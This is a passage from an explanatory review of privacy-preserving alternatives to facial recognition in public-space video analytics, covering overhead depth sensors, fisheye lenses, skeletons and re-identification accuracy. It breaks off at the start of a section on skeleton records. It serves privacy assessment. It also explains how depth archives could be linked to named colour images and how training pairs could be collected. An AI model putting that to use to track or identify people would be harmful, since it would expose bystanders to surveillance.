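# Privacy-preserving alternatives to facial recognition in public-space video analytics: overhead sensing, skeletons, and what they protect

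## What facial recognition exposes, and what a replacement must be tested for

Video analytics software extracts information from camera footage, such as how many people are on a platform, which way a crowd is moving, or whether somebody has fallen on an escalator. Railway stations, shops and city authorities use it because their staff can't watch every screen. Facial recognition, one video analytics technique, compares a face in the footage with stored photographs of known people, and can name someone who was only walking past. San Francisco and Berkeley have banned facial recognition, and several US states have banned or limited its use by police (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety*).

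Operators who want counts and alerts without identifying people commonly use three substitutes. They mount cameras overhead, pointing down, so that the picture shows hair and shoulders more than faces. They process the video on or beside the camera (edge processing) and send only the results onward. Or they discard the image of a person and keep a skeleton, meaning the positions of the joints. Vendors and researchers often describe these measures, and sensors that record distance or heat instead of colour, as privacy-friendly. Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) compared eight sensor types in *MultiGait* and call many of those claims about sensors unsubstantiated. The concern for the people on camera is identity exposure, which is how far a record lets someone name a person, link that person's records, or learn private facts about them.

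A commuter crosses the same station concourse every weekday. She comes in by the north entrance at about ten past eight, buys coffee some mornings, and takes the stairs to platform 4. She has given no one a reason to watch her. What do the cameras store about her, and what could someone do with it?

### From the camera to the database

The system that Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues designed for existing public cameras is a typical example. A camera captures a stream of still frames. A detection network, in their case YOLOv5, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each person in a frame. Nothing yet connects the commuter's box in one frame to her box in the next. A tracking program, ByteTrack, connects them by giving each person a number and keeping it from frame to frame, so the system can follow each person's path across the floor.

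Next, in feature extraction, the software computes a compact description of the person in the box, which might cover their face, clothing or skeleton. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues extract joint positions and use them to recognise actions and flag unusual behaviour. In the matching step, the software compares descriptions from different cameras and gives people who match one shared "global" number. Finally, it writes the results to a database.

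In this design, the database holds the global number, the camera, the time, the position and size of the bounding box, the recognised action and an abnormality score. It holds no images. These fields give the operator live occupancy figures, running totals and a heat map of the last 24 hours. The system's metadata consists of stored results like these and any skeletons or numerical descriptions the operator keeps.

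Facial recognition accounts for only two of these stages, feature extraction and matching. An operator who removes it still has the detector, the tracker and the database, and can use another description of the person in place of the face. After one morning without facial recognition, the system has still recorded the commuter as a number, with a list of times and positions and the label "walking".

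### How a face becomes a name

Face matching works by turning pictures into lists of numbers. A neural network takes in a photograph of a face and puts out an embedding, typically a few hundred numbers long. Its developers train it on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) set out the rest of the procedure in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They used ArcFace, a widely used face model, to compute an embedding for every image in a gallery ahead of time. They then computed one for the new image, the probe, and compared it with each stored embedding by cosine similarity:

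cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system ranks the gallery images by this figure, and the top image is the best candidate. If the gallery contains driving-licence photographs, the candidate comes with a name and an address.

Some face in the gallery is always the closest match to the probe, even when the person in the probe isn't in the gallery. As a gallery grows, so does the chance that it contains a stranger who looks very like the probe. Argueta and colleagues searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images and put the closest wrong match from each into a six-photo police lineup. Larger galleries made witnesses more likely to choose the innocent person and more confident in that choice. The researchers also recount the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, where an examiner picked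 the ninth-ranked of 243 candidates. Face matching therefore exposes people who were never near the camera to false suspicion, and counting correct identifications doesn't measure that harm.

Once facial recognition has correctly named someone, the name can be used to find other records about them. In September 2026, Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* described an experimental tool from Clearview AI, which sells face search to government agencies. The tool starts from a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

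### Clothing and outline as a substitute for the face

Appearance-based analytics follows people by clothing, colour and body outline in ordinary images, and the calculation is almost the same. The survey *Evolution of ReID* (2025) writes it in one line. Given a query image q and a gallery of images g₁ to gₙ, compute an embedding f of each and choose

g* = the gᵢ that minimises d( f(q), f(gᵢ) )

where d is a distance between embeddings. Nothing in the formula refers to a face.

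The training pushes the network towards whatever separates people. *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) uses a common method called batch-hard triplet loss. For each training image, called the anchor, the method finds the least similar image of the same person and the most similar image of somebody else. The penalty is the anchor's distance to the first image, minus its distance to the second, plus a fixed margin. Lowering the penalty draws a person's images together and pushes lookalikes away. In ordinary side-view footage, the network ends up relying heavily on the colour and texture of clothes, according to *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, the same three researchers' report on TVRID, a contest in matching people filmed from overhead.

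Person re-identification works very well over short periods. Market-1501, a standard test collection, contains 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025). In *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*, Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023) coarsened those images and reduced their colours, and an ordinary matching model still ranked the right person first for 90.7% of queries. A model that compared each query with the average of each person's gallery images did so for 97.7%.

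For the commuter, this means that a red coat seen at the north entrance is enough to find her again on the stairs to platform 4, though she may wear a grey one tomorrow. Matching by clothes works well within a day but poorly across weeks, whereas height, build and gait last much longer. A replacement for facial recognition could therefore match clothes poorly and still link her Monday trip to her Friday one.

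### Naming, linking and attribute inference

Three different things can go wrong for her, and they call for different evidence.

*Naming* attaches a record to a known person, such as an entry in a staff list or an identity photograph. *Linking* establishes that two records show the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is. *Attribute inference* deduces a characteristic such as sex, age or illness from a record. A system could link the commuter's crossings for a year without naming her, or guess her sex from a single frame without linking it to any other.

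"Re-identification" means linking in computer vision but usually means naming in privacy law. Delécluse and colleagues define the computer vision task as deciding whether observations from separate cameras show the same individual. The legal sense is restoring an identity to data from which somebody had removed it. An engineer can thus truthfully advertise "privacy-preserving re-identification", meaning that the system links people without photographs of their faces, while a lawyer may read the phrase as a contradiction. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe an earlier tracking system, REVAMP²T, whose designers made this distinction. They destroyed each image after processing, matched people by abstract features that humans cannot interpret, and said they aimed to differentiate between people rather than personally identify them.

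Linking a person's records is different from naming her, but it makes naming more harmful. Somebody who identifies a commuter from one Tuesday's crossing learns where she was for all her recorded crossings that year if the records are linked, rather than only where she was that Tuesday.

Attribute inference requires very little information. Maris and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women in the Market-1501 images, where always answering "man" would be right 57.0% of the time. The classifier was right 81.3% of the time on the original images and 63.4% on images reduced to two coloured pixels. The two-pixel result is too close to guessing to be reliable for one person, but over thousands of passers-by it is enough to build a crude profile of a crowd.

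### The reference gallery, and how far the gap still holds

To name a person by biometric matching, a system needs a reference gallery, a set of labelled records of known people. Face galleries are very large. The app that US immigration agents use draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A company profile on the trade site Biometric Update puts Clearview AI's collection at over 70 billion public images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already using 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people in its tests in 2019, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, reports results from a NIST search across 12 million identities. *WebFace260M* (2022) describes a cleaned research set of 42 million faces from 2 million people.

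Nothing similar is publicly available for walking styles or for bodies seen from above. Todt and colleagues tabulate the main gait collections, and Delécluse and colleagues describe the overhead ones.

| Collection | What it contains | People |
|---|---|---|
| NIST identification test | police portraits of faces | 12 million |
| WebFace42M | faces from the web | 2 million |
| OU-ISIR LP-Age | gait, laboratory, one session | 63,846 |
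| GREW | gait, 882 cameras in public places | 26,345 |
| Gait3D | gait, 39 cameras | 4,000 |
| TVPR2 | overhead colour and depth images | just over 1,000 |
| TVRID | overhead colour and depth images | 86 |

Work from the second half of 2026 has not closed the gap. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) and *DPAGait* (2026) still test on GREW and Gait3D. *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding* (2026) describes a new benchmark of 1,001 people as large-scale, and *GaitFace* (2026), which pairs faces with gait at distances of up to 100 metres, has 70 people. The largest gait collection in the table covers fewer than a hundredth as many people as the NIST face test. These research sets also identify their subjects by number, so they are nearly useless for finding out a stranger's name, though they are good for training a model.

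A commuter is much safer from a search of the whole population by gait than from one by face. She is less protected from someone interested in her in particular, who needs only one labelled recording of her walk to make a gallery. Police forces have also begun to build gait galleries. Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round* reported that in 2019 the Chinese company Watrix had a database of wanted people's gaits, drawn from a larger one of 30,000. More recently, Biometric Update has reported that a court in an EU murder case accepted gait and body structure as evidence, and that Ireland's justice minister wants gait biometrics for the police. Institutions have collected few gait galleries so far, but a camera that records faces and bodies together could end that shortage wherever it is installed.

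### Reading an accuracy figure

Most experiments on recognition report rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the best match in the gallery is the right person. This figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With one gallery record for each of N people, chance is 1/N. An accuracy of 30% is poor for a door lock, but in a gallery of 1,000 people it is 300 times better than chance and would help someone narrow down a list of suspects.

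Results also depend on when the recordings were made. Todt and colleagues filmed 199 people walking past depth cameras, thermal cameras, lidar, radar and Wi-Fi receivers. Within a single session, the best recognition method for each sensor exceeded 99%, apart from radar, where it exceeded 80%; chance was about 0.5%. But the training and test walks came from the same visit, with people wearing the same shoes and clothes. When a whole session was held out for testing, existing methods generalised poorly. The single-session result is good evidence that these sensors allow linking within a day, but not yet that they would recognise the commuter next month. Later methods may do better.

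Rank-1 accuracy assumes a closed set, in which every query has a true match in the gallery. A police watchlist at a station is an open set, since nearly everyone who walks by is absent from it. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) explains the two error rates that apply to open sets. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that return somebody anyway. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for listed people that miss them. Operators balance the two by setting a similarity threshold, but a threshold can fail when image quality drops. One that Pangelinan and colleagues set using good photographs recognised fewer than 2% of listed people as listed once the query images became bad enough.

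Some recent work reports both closed-set and open-set results. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) measures rank-1 accuracy on a closed set and then, for the open-set test, treats a random 20% of identities as absent from the gallery. At a station, a far larger share of people would be absent from the gallery. If 100,000 unlisted people pass in a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces a thousand false alarms.

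Closed-set figures can therefore overstate the danger of naming, but they are a better guide to linking inside a building. Delécluse and colleagues assume that each person passes under the camera twice, once entering and once leaving, and they pair entries with exits to minimize the total distance between embeddings. That assumption is roughly true on a concourse with a sensor at every door. To find where the commuter left, someone need only compare her with the people who left in the next few minutes, perhaps two hundred, and a crude description of her body may be enough to pick her out.

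### Who might misuse the records

The operator already holds all the data and can decide to use it for a new purpose, for instance by keeping matching data overnight instead of deleting it at closing time as before. An employee with a login may know the commuter personally. That employee can identify her without a gallery by seeing her walk in one morning, then look up her other records in the database. A customer who buys movement data may hold timestamped purchase records from the coffee stand. The police can request or demand the records, and they are the party most likely to own a large gallery.

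Intruders may need more luck than skill to obtain face images, because operators sometimes leave databases exposed. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* described a misconfigured 450-gigabyte database belonging to ClarityCheck, a reverse image search service, that exposed more than nine million images. An operator that stores no faces cannot leak them, which is a solid advantage of any substitute that really avoids storing them. An intruder could still do damage with the metadata.

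How much damage an attacker can do depends on technical effort as well as access. A fixed attacker applies a recognition model trained on unprotected data, while an adaptive attacker knows which protection the operator used and trains a model on data protected in the same way. If a station blurs its images, a model trained only on sharp ones may fail, which can be mistaken for privacy if nobody tests a model trained on blurred images. Maris and colleagues tested this kind of adaptive attack for inferring sex and age. They pixelated face photographs, reduced the colours, added random noise, and trained classifiers on the result. The classifiers got sex right about 66% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, and chose the right one of nine age bands about 32% of the time, against 11.1%.

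Few studies run tests of this kind. Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, reviewed 32 papers on recognising what people do while hiding who they are, and fewer than 10% had tested against an attacker who adapts to the protection. Most of the field's reassuring results therefore don't show how well a method would withstand such an attacker.

### The argument to be tested

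A system can match images of the same person without recording a face. Delécluse and colleagues show that depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance instead of a colour, are enough to match people going in with people coming out. They also hold that these images inherently preserve privacy because they omit the face and other identifying features. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues prefer skeletons partly because the face goes unrecognised and, they write, the results are neutral as to sex and race. Both papers make a version of the usual argument for replacing facial recognition, which is that nobody can be identified without a face and the data are therefore harmless.

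The claim that no face is recorded can be checked at a particular site. It is true of some overhead sensors but not others, depending on the angle and on what the camera discards. The claim that nobody can be identified without a face is ambiguous. It is largely right for now if it means that strangers cannot be named in bulk, because of the gallery gap. But if it means that records of the same person cannot be linked, the single-session results of Todt and colleagues already contradict it. Even if both claims held, a record could still do harm by revealing an illness or an age without identifying anyone. Ul Amin and colleagues similarly conclude that removing faces or switching to skeletons does not by itself guarantee privacy, and that each such claim needs a test against an explicit attack.

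A convincing test for the commuter would use recordings of her from different weeks, in different coats and shoes. The attacker would train on the protected records and search for her in two galleries, one that includes her and one that doesn't. The researchers would report separately how often the attacker correctly names her, links her recordings and infers her attributes, each beside the rate expected by chance.

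## Ceiling-mounted cameras: what the view from above hides and what it still shows

Suppose the station replaces the camera at the north entrance with a ceiling sensor pointing straight down. The commuter now shows up as hair and two shoulders, with a shoe appearing in front and then behind. Apart from privacy, operators have reason to like this view because people often block one another from a wall camera, whereas an overhead camera can usually separate one head from the next even in a tight crowd. Martini, Paolanti and Frontoni (2020), in *Open-World Person Re-Identification With RGBD Camera*, write that filming shoppers from above reduces how much they hide each other and avoids recording their faces. They draw on two years of observing 10.4 million shoppers in several countries.

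### From distances to a head count

Many overhead counters work from depth images, which record distance instead of colour. People are easy to find in them, because a head is nearer to the ceiling than anything around it. Time-of-flight sensors, such as Microsoft's Kinect V2, send out infrared light and measure how long it takes to come back. Stereo sensors have two lenses side by side. They find the same spot in both pictures and work out its distance from how far it has shifted:

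Z = f B / s

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. Distant objects shift less, so a one-pixel mistake in s causes an error in Z that grows roughly with Z². A stereo sensor on a high ceiling covers more floor but measures heads less precisely.

Luna, Losada-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021), in *People re-identification using depth and intensity information from an overhead camera*, describe how to detect a person in this image. They subtract each pixel's distance from the height of the sensor to get the height of each surface above the floor. With the sensor at 3.36 m, a reading of 1.70 m means that something is 1.66 m tall. They then delete everything below 1 m or above 2.2 m, which removes the floor and luggage, but also toddlers. Their program divides what remains into blocks of 20 by 20 pixels, averages the heights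 in each block, and takes the highest average as the person's height.

Software can count people by following these peaks from frame to frame and adding one whenever a peak crosses a line across the doorway. *Are depth field cameras preserving anonymity?* (Appert-Rolland and Habet, 2024) reports that learning-based versions can now track individuals in crowds of up to three people per square metre. This process also measures the commuter's height, so a sensor bought only for counting may already collect information that helps to identify her.

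Colour cameras need a trained detector, and detectors trained on ordinary footage have learned to find people who are upright in the picture. In the round image from a wide-angle ceiling camera, people's heads point away from the centre, so some people appear upside down. Specialised detectors such as RAPiD therefore draw bounding boxes at any angle.

### Where the face comes back into view

Whether a ceiling camera films faces depends on where people stand. Put the camera at 3 m and the commuter's face at 1.6 m, a vertical gap of 1.4 m. If she is d metres away across the floor, the line from the camera to her face slopes down at an angle of

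α = arctan(1.4 / d)

When she is directly beneath the camera, α is 90° and the picture shows the top of her head. At 1.4 m, α is 45°, and her forehead and nose begin to show. At 4 m it is about 19°, which is close to the view from an ordinary wall camera. If she is walking towards the camera at that distance, it films her nearly face-on.

The lens determines how many of these positions appear in the picture. A lens pointing straight down with a field of view F takes in faces out to 1.4 × tan(F/2) metres. *Overhead fisheye cameras for indoor monitoring* (2024) gives 60–100° as the usual range for surveillance lenses, or 0.8 m for the narrowest and 1.7 m for the widest. At the edge of the narrow lens's picture, the line of sight still slopes at 60°, and a face is mostly hair and forehead. A fisheye lens covers 165–200°, so one camera can take in a whole room. Operators choose fisheye lenses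 because they need fewer cameras, but these lenses also film people near the walls from the side, which makes their faces visible.

Those faces are small. The cameras in the Boston University fisheye paper had 3,072 by 2,048 pixels and a 185° lens. If the lens spread its view evenly over the shorter side of the picture, each degree would get about 11 pixels, and a face 16 cm wide at 4 m would be about 24 pixels across. Real fisheye lenses compress the edge of the picture further. Face recognition works poorly on faces that small, but doubling the sensor's resolution in each direction would double the face's width in pixels, and operators tend to replace old cameras with better ones.

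Looking up can also expose a person's face to the camera. If the commuter stops 1.4 m from the camera and tilts her head back by 25° to read the departure board, the camera films her face from an angle of 20°, about the same as at 4 m with her head level. Luna and colleagues argue that their viewing angles are too small to show faces, which is plausible for a narrow view from above. But their subjects wore masks in two of the three sets of recordings, so those recordings can't confirm it. An operator who promises that a ceiling camera films no faces should be able to give its height and field of view, and show sample pictures from the edge of the frame.

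### When counting needs linking

Wide lenses bring another complication. If two cameras cover the same floor, both of them count the commuter, and the operator must subtract the duplicates:

N = N₁ + N₂ − M

where N₁ and N₂ are the two cameras' counts and M is the number of people whom the software has matched between them. Even a plain head count can therefore require linking.

The fisheye researchers tested this over three days in a 187 m² classroom with up to 87 people in it. A single camera gave the exact count in only about half of the frames and was within ten people in 76–79% of them. With two cameras and matching, the average error fell to 1.6 people, and the count was within five in 92% of frames. Both sets of figures look better than they would for a busier room, because the classroom was mostly empty on one of the three days.

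The method matches people by location rather than appearance. The program takes a person's position in one picture, assumes a height of 168 cm, and calculates where that person should appear in the other picture. It then looks for the person nearest that point. A more careful version tries 21 heights from 150 to 190 cm. Each match applies only to a single moment, so the software can discard it as soon as it has counted the people.

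*Spatio-Visual Fusion-Based Person Re-Identification for Overhead Fisheye Images* (Cokbas, Ishwar and Konrad, 2022) compared matching people by location and by appearance on FRIDA, a dataset showing 20 people from three synchronised fisheye cameras. Location alone matched 94–95% of people correctly, and combining it with appearance raised this to 97.3%. Using appearance alone, a neural network's embeddings matched 79.5% and colour histograms 63.8%. Each search covered at most ten people, because the researchers split the 20 into two halves. For the two cameras furthest apart, the embeddings' accuracy was only 66.9%, because a person who looks large and foreshortened from one camera looks tiny and side-on from the other.

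In a separate counting test with up to 80 people, adding embeddings to location cut the average error from 6.1 people to 5.5, a small gain for creating a description of everyone in the room. A count can also be right despite mistakes that would ruin surveillance. Cokbas and colleagues point out that if the software swaps the commuter and the man beside her, the total is still correct. An operator who wants only occupancy figures has little need to recognise anybody from one moment to the next.

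### Pairing entries with exits

Transport planners want to know where passengers from each entrance go, which head counts can't show. Suppose 100 people enter a station from the north and 100 from the south, and 100 leave by each of two platforms. The counts would be the same whether everyone from the north went to platform 4 or each entrance's passengers split evenly between the platforms. To tell these cases apart, and so decide where to widen a staircase, the planner has to link people's entries to their exits.

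Delécluse and colleagues argue that matching people by depth gives planners the movement patterns they need to manage crowds and improve transport networks, without using faces or storing personal data. They also call for limits on what data is stored and for how long, and warn against unauthorised tracking. Their argument is a good one for measuring flows, because a planner needs totals for each route, can tolerate some wrong matches, and has no use for a commuter's record once she has left the building.

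Linking over such short periods doesn't take sophisticated software. Luna and colleagues used three frames of each person and measured height, the number of pixels in thin horizontal slices through the head and shoulders, and the brightness of each part in infrared. They paired exits with the right entry for 20 of 21 people (95.2%) in the first set, 22 of 24 (91.7%) in the second and all 23 in the third. The program ran on an ordinary PC and could compare a person with 10,000 stored records in a second. Luna and colleagues partly blame the weakest result on a camera mounted at 3.40 m instead of 2.76 m, but the effect of height remains uncertain because that camera also recorded only three frames a second instead of thirty.

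Delécluse and colleagues used short sequences, which also capture how people move, and a much larger collection, TVPR2, in which just over 1,000 people walked under a ceiling sensor, turned round and walked back. The network ranked the right person first for 88.4% of queries using depth alone, and for 99.5% using depth and colour. According to *TVPR\2 Dataset*, a page by VRAI, the laboratory that recorded the collection, the subjects were aged 19 to 36 and included three pairs of twins. A real crowd would also include children and stooped pensioners, so its members may be easier to tell apart.

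Larger groups made the task harder. When Delécluse and colleagues varied the number of people in the TVPR2 test, depth-only accuracy fell from nearly 100% for small groups to about 86% for the largest. They recovered much of the loss with the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955 for assigning one set of things to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose the commuter enters with one stranger, and both later leave. She is the person at exit 1. The numbers are distances between embeddings:

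| | Exit 1 (commuter) | Exit 2 (stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter's entry | 3 | 8 |
| Stranger's entry | 2 | 4 |

If the software gives each entry its nearest exit, both people get exit 1, which must be wrong for one of them. Cokbas and colleagues use a faster "greedy" method that takes the smallest number in the table first. Here it would pair the stranger with exit 1 and leave the commuter with exit 2, so both would be wrong. The Hungarian algorithm compares complete sets of pairs. The right pairing costs 3 + 4 = 7 and the swapped one 8 + 2 = 10, so it chooses the right one. In general, for n entries and n exits, it finds the one-to-one assignment π that minimises

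D(1, π(1)) + D(2, π(2)) + … + D(n, π(n))

On TVPR2 this raised the share of correct pairs from 88.4% to 94.6%. On two smaller collections, the share rose from 78.6% to 100% (GODPR, recorded by Luna and colleagues) and from 60.7% to 100% (BIWI). The improvement came entirely from knowing that each person who went in also came out exactly once; the sensor collected no extra information about anybody. A description too vague to pick the commuter out of a crowd can therefore still link her two passages, because the software has accounted for everyone else.

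This works only while the assumption holds. If the commuter leaves by a door without a sensor, the algorithm still matches her entry to someone else's exit, and that mistake can cause other mismatches. The method suits a museum room well, but a station needs sensors on every door and staircase, and even then a train may bring in 300 people who never entered from the street.

Accuracy also fell on datasets the network hadn't been trained on. Delécluse and colleagues trained it on TVPR2 and applied it unchanged to GODPR, where depth alone gave 47.8%, or 56.7% after the Hungarian step. On BIWI it gave 25.0%, or 50.0% after that step, though BIWI shows people from the front and the network had been trained only on views from above. Someone who stole depth records and ran a model trained elsewhere on them would face a similar loss of accuracy, but the operator wouldn't, because it can record and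 label its own passengers under its own sensors.

### The TVRID competition

TVRID, which Delécluse and colleagues organised for the 2026 International Conference on Pattern Recognition, measured how much a wider range of teams could extract from overhead footage. It had 147 registered participants and 33 final submissions. The organisers filmed 86 people with four overhead RealSense cameras that recorded colour and depth simultaneously. The people walked over level ground, up and down a stepladder, and past a camera with an oblique view. The ladder stopped teams from relying on height alone, since someone standing on a step is closer to the sensor.

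Each person passed under every camera in both directions. The teams had to match inward with outward passages at the same camera, people climbing with people descending, and the level view with the oblique one, and the organisers averaged the three results. They ran the whole contest three times: with colour images, with depth images, and with a colour image as the query and depth images as the gallery. The figures are rank-1 accuracy:

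| Track | Best | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Depth | 98.9% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Colour to depth | 99.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |

The best results suggest that depth hardly protects people at all, although the average and median suggest that it protects them quite well. The best results matter more for judging privacy because an attacker needs only one good method, and the winners have described theirs. The medians also understate what a typical competent team achieved. Five entrants had the same depth score, 22.41%, and probably submitted the same model or a very similar one. Other teams had concentrated on colour, including one that scored 100% on colour and 47.3% on depth.

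The team that won the depth track, led by Jin-Hui Jiang, adapted a CLIP-family model, which maps images and text into a shared embedding space. During training, they pushed each depth embedding towards the colour embedding of the same person. The colour images thus helped the network learn which differences in shape matter, although the network received only depth images in the test.

Kumar, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *IIT Patna at "ICPR 2026 TVRID Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification"*, reached 90.4% on depth without such elaborate training. They converted distances into false colours so that they could use a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The network had only 2.2 million parameters.

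The contest was easier than a station in several ways. Kumar and colleagues trained on the 62 people the organisers had set aside for training, which left at most 24 for the test, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time or slightly more. The median for colour to depth is only about twice that. The subjects were volunteers following a set path, and a typical passage lasted 15 seconds, with each camera capturing two or three seconds of it.

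The 98.9% accuracy would fall in a bigger crowd. For a rough estimate, suppose the gallery held 24 people and every stranger in it had the same small, independent chance of looking more like the commuter than she does herself. Accuracy would then fall to about 91% among 200 people and 61% among 1,000. The true decline would probably be slower, because real mistakes cluster around lookalikes and bad recordings. Roughly 200 people might leave the station in the few minutes after she arrives, and in a crowd that size the best depth method would still usually find her.

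### From a colour picture to a depth record

Colour-to-depth matching matters most for privacy because it connects records that carry no name to pictures that often do. Suppose the station's archive holds a year of depth clips and no colour, but someone there has one colour clip of the commuter, from an overhead camera above the ticket counter where she gave her name. A model that compares only depth with depth can't use that clip, but one trained on both kinds of image places them in the same embedding space. That person can then search the archive with the colour clip and attach her name to every depth record that matches.

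To train such a model, an attacker needs colour and depth images of the same people. The Kinect that Appert-Rolland and Habet used can record both, but they chose to save only depth. On similar equipment, recording only depth is a software setting, so an operator could turn colour on for an afternoon and collect the training pairs, along with a few named examples.

TVRID's colour queries came from the same overhead cameras as its depth images, so it didn't test this threat with photographs taken from other angles. Matching a passport photograph to the top of somebody's head would be much harder, since the two pictures have little in common. Matching an image from an ordinary wall camera would be somewhere in between in difficulty.

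The organisers still took the result seriously. In their paper on matching by depth, the same three researchers had described depth images as inherently preserving privacy. In the competition report, Delécluse and colleagues ask whether this still holds if software can reliably link depth to colour, and conclude that depth is "not automatically privacy-guaranteeing under cross-modal linkage". In their view, the protection depends on who might attack, who has access to the records, and what colour images exist elsewhere. They add that the view from above already limits what a colour image shows of a face. For the station, any assessment of the depth archive must therefore also consider the camera at the ticket counter.

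### Minutes, days and months

In TVPR2 and TVRID, each person's two passages took place almost back to back, in the same clothes. The results are therefore useful evidence about linking someone's passages within one visit, but provide very little evidence about linking the commuter's Monday to her Friday. Tests with other cameras have the same problem. Conventional tests of person re-identification assume that people don't change their clothes, which *DeepChange* (2021), a collection of surveillance footage made to correct this, describes as valid only in the short term.

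Some developers want to recognise people across visits. Martini and colleagues, who recorded TVPR2, want shops to tell regular customers from occasional ones and relate their habits to what they spend. They tested whether a network could pick out 100 known people when strangers also walked by. The network recognised nearly all of the known people only at a setting that also mistook about 30% of the strangers for known people. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 new visitors would mistake about 300 of them for returning customers. The network used colour as well as depth, and the known people had come back immediately rather than on a later visit.

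The best overhead evidence on linking people across days comes from Haque, Alahi and Fei-Fei's *Recurrent Attention Models for Depth-Based Person Identification* (2016). They filmed 12 people from above over several days, with about 25 videos and an average of five sets of clothes per person. People carried coffee and laptops, and some wore hats. Their model identified the right person from depth sequences 55.6% of the time, against 8.3% by chance. Karianakis, Liu and colleagues raised this to 76.3% in *Reinforced Temporal Attention and Split-Rate Transfer for Depth-Based Person Re-Identification* (2017). They started with a network trained on colour images, which are plentiful, kept its first layers and retrained the rest on depth data.

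A gallery of twelve people is very small, but some real galleries are no bigger. Both models learned from labelled recordings of the people they later identified, so the test resembles a ceiling sensor in an office whose manager has a staff list. In that office, identifying people correctly three times out of four would be enough to reconstruct most of an employee's comings and goings.

None of these overhead collections tests recognition after months, and the closest evidence comes from other angles. TUM-GAID, a collection filmed from the side, includes 32 people who returned three months later in different clothes. Karianakis and colleagues trained their system on the first session and identified 59.4% of the returning people from the depth of their bodies, against 50.0% from colour. Both figures are far above the roughly 3% expected by chance, though the gap between them amounts to only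 three people. Depth also has the advantage that the colour of a coat doesn't affect it. When the researchers added a colour image of the head, accuracy rose to 75.0%. A ceiling camera would get less from the head because it mostly films hair.

Results are similar on BIWI, a dataset of people filmed from the front. Of its 50 people, 28 came back on another day, most of them in different clothes (Munaro 2013, *BIWI RGBD-ID Dataset*). Karianakis and colleagues trained on the first day's depth recordings and identified 50.0% correctly on the later day, with chance at 2%. Delécluse and colleagues report higher figures for BIWI, but these may not be comparable. They count 78 individuals, the total if the 28 returning people are counted twice, so some of their matches may come from within a single day.

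These results make it likely that overhead depth recordings contain some information that could help identify a person months later. How much is unknown, because cameras capture leg length, posture and stride far better from the side or front than from the ceiling. Filming the same few hundred people from overhead in January and again in June would be an inexpensive test.

People, as well as software, can recognise someone from above. Appert-Rolland and Habet recorded colleagues at their laboratory walking under a Kinect 2.82 m above the floor, partly on stairs. Several months later they showed 24 of the depth videos to six of the people in them and asked each to find their own. They left out anyone with an obvious giveaway such as a bun or a backpack. Four of the six succeeded, though some had said beforehand that it would be impossible. They mentioned walking speed, a movement of the arm,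 a swaying head, and "the way people walk".

The researchers had expected to find a level of pixelation that would make people anonymous, but three of the four volunteers recognised themselves even at the coarsest level, where each block of 8 by 8 pixels had become one. The study is tiny, and the task was made easier because the volunteers knew their own video was in the set and could try again with a sharper picture if they chose wrongly. They were also recognising an old recording of themselves, so the months in between tested their memory more than the stability of their walk. The result is still relevant to the employee who knows the commuter personally and can open the depth archive.

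## Replacing the image with a skeleton: what is removed and what accuracy is lost

A depth archive still holds a moving picture of the commuter's body. An operator who wants to keep less can delete the picture and store only the positions of her joints. Software can use this skeleton to detect that she has fallen on the stairs, but not that she has left her suitcase on the platform.

### From pixels to joints

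A pose estimator is a neural network that finds joints in an image. In the common "top-down" design, a person detector first crops the frame around the commuter. The network then produces one heatmap per joint, a coarse grid over the crop in which each cell has a score for how likely it is to contain that joint. To locate her left knee, for example, the software takes the highest-scoring cell in the knee's heatmap and usually keeps the score as a confidence value. Developers train the network on photographs with marked joints, adjusting it until each heatmap peaks at the marked joint.

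"Bottom-up" estimators process the whole frame at once and then work out which joints belong to whom. Yu, Scheck and colleagues (2023), in *Human Pose Estimation in Monocular Omnidirectional Top-View Images*, timed both bottom-up and top-down networks. HRNet, a top-down network, took 89 milliseconds per person, while the faster version of the bottom-up CenterNet took 53 milliseconds per image, however many people were in it. HRNet was far more accurate, but on their workstation it would have needed nearly two seconds for a frame with 20 people.

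The system extracts skeletons from each frame separately, then uses tracking numbers to link each person's skeletons into a sequence. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) also filled in missing joints and smoothed the positions over eight frames, so the stored movements are partly reconstructed.

### What one record holds

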